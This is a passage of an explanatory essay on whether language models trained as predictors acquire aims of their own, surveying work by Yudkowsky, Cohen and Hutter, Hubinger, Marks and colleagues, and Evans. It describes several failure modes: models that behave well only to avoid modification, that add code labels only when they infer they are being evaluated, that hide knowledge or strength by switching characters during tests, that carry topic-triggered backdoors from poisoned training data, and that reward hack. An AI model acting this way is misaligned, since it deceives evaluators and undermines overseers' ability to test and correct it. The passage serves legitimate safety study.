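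Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting an agent can take more ability than being one, which weakens the hope that a predictor will be no more capable than the agents it learned from. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The author chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them, but a predictor is given the product, 8,051, first, and can give the next number a high probability only if it works out the factors. Predictors also have a fixed number of steps to process text that somebody may have spent hours writing. To predict which mistakes a person will make, a model may need more knowledge than that person has.

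Critics in the comments agreed that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but they objected to Yudkowsky's comparison with the task of being a human. That task has no fixed upper limit either, since a cleverer person would be better at many human tasks. And a difficult training task doesn't guarantee that a model will master it. Yudkowsky had already accepted that language models wouldn't factor very large numbers, so the argument shows only that the training data don't set an upper limit on a predictor's ability.

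Predicting non-human agents can also require abilities that the agents themselves don't need. A chess engine may search for an hour before each move, while its emulator has to predict the move in one pass. A market model has to anticipate thousands of traders, which no single trader needs to do. This extra ability doesn't give the predictor a goal, but later training can put it to use, as it did when Jiao and colleagues retrained the output layer of Maia-2.

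### Could a model have aims that no recorded agent had?

Prediction alone can accidentally produce something like a new aim. If a light always shines above a rat's food, a model trained to predict the rat may learn to head for the light, even though the rat was after the food. The more worrying suggestion is that part of the network could pursue its own aim and use the predictions to achieve it.

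Cohen and Hutter's remaining answers to this suggestion don't depend on the data being human. One argument for the suggestion, which Yudkowsky made in 2008, is that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to. Whatever makes that decision has the goal of predicting accurately, and it might conclude that control over the world would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in the experience of this part of the network, its choices have only affected a computation that ends with a prediction. It could also believe that its choices affect a physical computer on Earth and, through that computer, the rest of the world. But this belief is more complicated and explains no more of its experience, so it has no reason to adopt it.

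A predictor has to consider many explanations of its data. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, suggested that one of them is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting it. The beings would copy our world faithfully until the predictor relied on this explanation, then insert a well-timed mistake that served their own interests. Cohen and Hutter object that the beings would first have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth influencing. An explanation that picks a world from the same range without involving any beings is simpler. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's starting probability, and describing the beings takes 50 bits, then the explanation with the beings starts out about a thousand trillion times less probable. Data on wolf tracks would also be an unlikely place to insert such a mistake.

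Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that training might produce an agent inside a network that behaves well only to avoid being changed, then pursues its own goal once in use. They were writing about reinforcement learning, and Cohen and Hutter consider whether the same could happen to an imitator. They argue that training would give such an agent no evidence that its world continues after the next weight update. Another part of the network would also have to predict what a person would do, leaving the agent only to approve the answer. That requires no intelligence, so training would tend to use the agent's weights for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter admit that this last point is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

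The point about what the agent could know is stronger for non-human records than for text, because a model trained on wolf tracks, for example, would learn nothing about evaluations or about being a model. The web, by contrast, contains many descriptions of how companies train, test and release AI models. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Llama on documents stating that it adds certain labels to its code only during evaluations. The model then added the labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

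### Shoggoths, routers and operating systems

Once developers train a predictor to be useful, the source of its aims is harder to identify. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about language models. At one end is the masked shoggoth, named after a tentacled monster from horror fiction. On this view, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to serve them, so it could in principle stop playing that role. At the other end is a view close to janus's, that the network has no goals of its own and is like an operating system running a simulation.

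The router view falls between these two. In it, a simple mechanism chooses which character the model plays. If developers train a model to keep users talking, for example, it might learn to switch characters until one of them succeeds. The system as a whole would then pursue that goal even if none of its characters had it. Marks and colleagues expect a router's goal to be fairly predictable from the training, and the model's behaviour at any moment would still look like some character's.

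A router could also deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. A test that looked for signs of lying might miss the switch. A chess model could similarly hide its strength by emulating a weak player whenever it recognized a test game.

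An experiment that Evans described to Qureshi shows how narrow the trigger for such a change can be. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. This shows that training can tie a change of character to a topic that few safety tests would cover, though it doesn't show that the model has a separate router.

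For their most striking evidence, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model likes, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers made 50 versions from five liked and five disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin was assigned to the liked task. The model consistently favoured that side, while the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each side about 50%.

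The Assistant's preferences had affected how the model completed the user's unfinished message, which the Assistant doesn't control. A pure predictor of ordinary text shouldn't do this. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired the preferences. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. Or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think the result favours any of these explanations.

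The last explanation doesn't require a human-like character. A model that predicts good outcomes will also predict that the coin lands well, as Paster and colleagues' gambling predictor does. If a model of wolves or markets showed the same bias after training for good results, that alone wouldn't be evidence of a hidden agent.

Other evidence counts against the strong shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats but left out the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Outside conversations, post-trained models like it usually show no more sign of consistent goals than pretrained models do. Evans, too, currently guesses that most sophisticated agency in language models works through personas, but thinks that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating at its task, may come from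 a drive that isn't fully part of the Assistant.

Agency doesn't need personas. Networks that started from random weights have become superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. They had no characters to draw on, so they learned whatever agency they have from scratch. Marks and colleagues expect language models to be different because they already contain many characters, and adapting one is easier than building a new agent. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

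This reasoning assumes that developers ask for things a human-like character might do. Marks and colleagues suggest it could fail if developers train models to work with data that people have no sense for, such as industrial sensor readings or genomes, or to run equipment directly in hundreds of factories. They have no experiment to support this suggestion.

The same reasoning suggests that the result of training a predictor to act depends on which agents, if any, it already emulates. Someone who trains a chess predictor to win can build on the players it emulates. A model of genomes has no recorded agents to build on, so training it to pursue a goal would have to create most of the agency from scratch. Data without agents may therefore make a pure predictor safer, but if its developers later train it to act, the resulting agent may be less familiar to them.

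### The actress who learns to predict drunks

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the idea that a model takes on the character of its data. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who has to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will do. She may become very good at acting drunk, but learning this won't make her drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse one patron with another.

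Yudkowsky and Soares use this against the hope that models will inherit human kindness. A model trained on the kindest things people ever wrote might express beautiful sentiments, but they think that would still be a performance.

The argument applies equally to hostility. If predicting kind people doesn't make a network kind, then predicting intruders doesn't make it want to break into computers, and predicting wolves doesn't make it hungry. Anyone who accepts the argument has less reason to worry that hostile records will make the network hostile. For most non-human data, this reassurance outweighs the lost hope of a kind network, because the records contain little kindness.

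Even if a model is only performing hostility, its output can do harm, just as an actress who plays a drunk driver convincingly, in a real car on a real road, may well crash it. The argument is about what the network would do when it isn't performing. It gives us reason to doubt that kind behaviour will continue in situations the data never covered, where we still want it. But it also gives us some reason to think that hostile behaviour might stop when the performance does, which is what we want.

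The comparison works best when there are many complicated people to predict. If the record comes from a single simple agent, there is no other agent to confuse it with. One of Acero's momentum traders follows a short rule about recent prices, and the easiest way to predict it is probably to apply the same rule, so predicting an agent that simple may differ little from working as it does.

Yudkowsky and Soares also explain why people are an exception. We often predict an angry friend by letting ourselves feel a little angry, which works because our brains are built alike. They argue that a language model can't use this shortcut, because it starts out nothing like the people it predicts. But a network trained on the output of another copy of itself does start out like its teacher. A preference for owls passed between such copies through lists of numbers.
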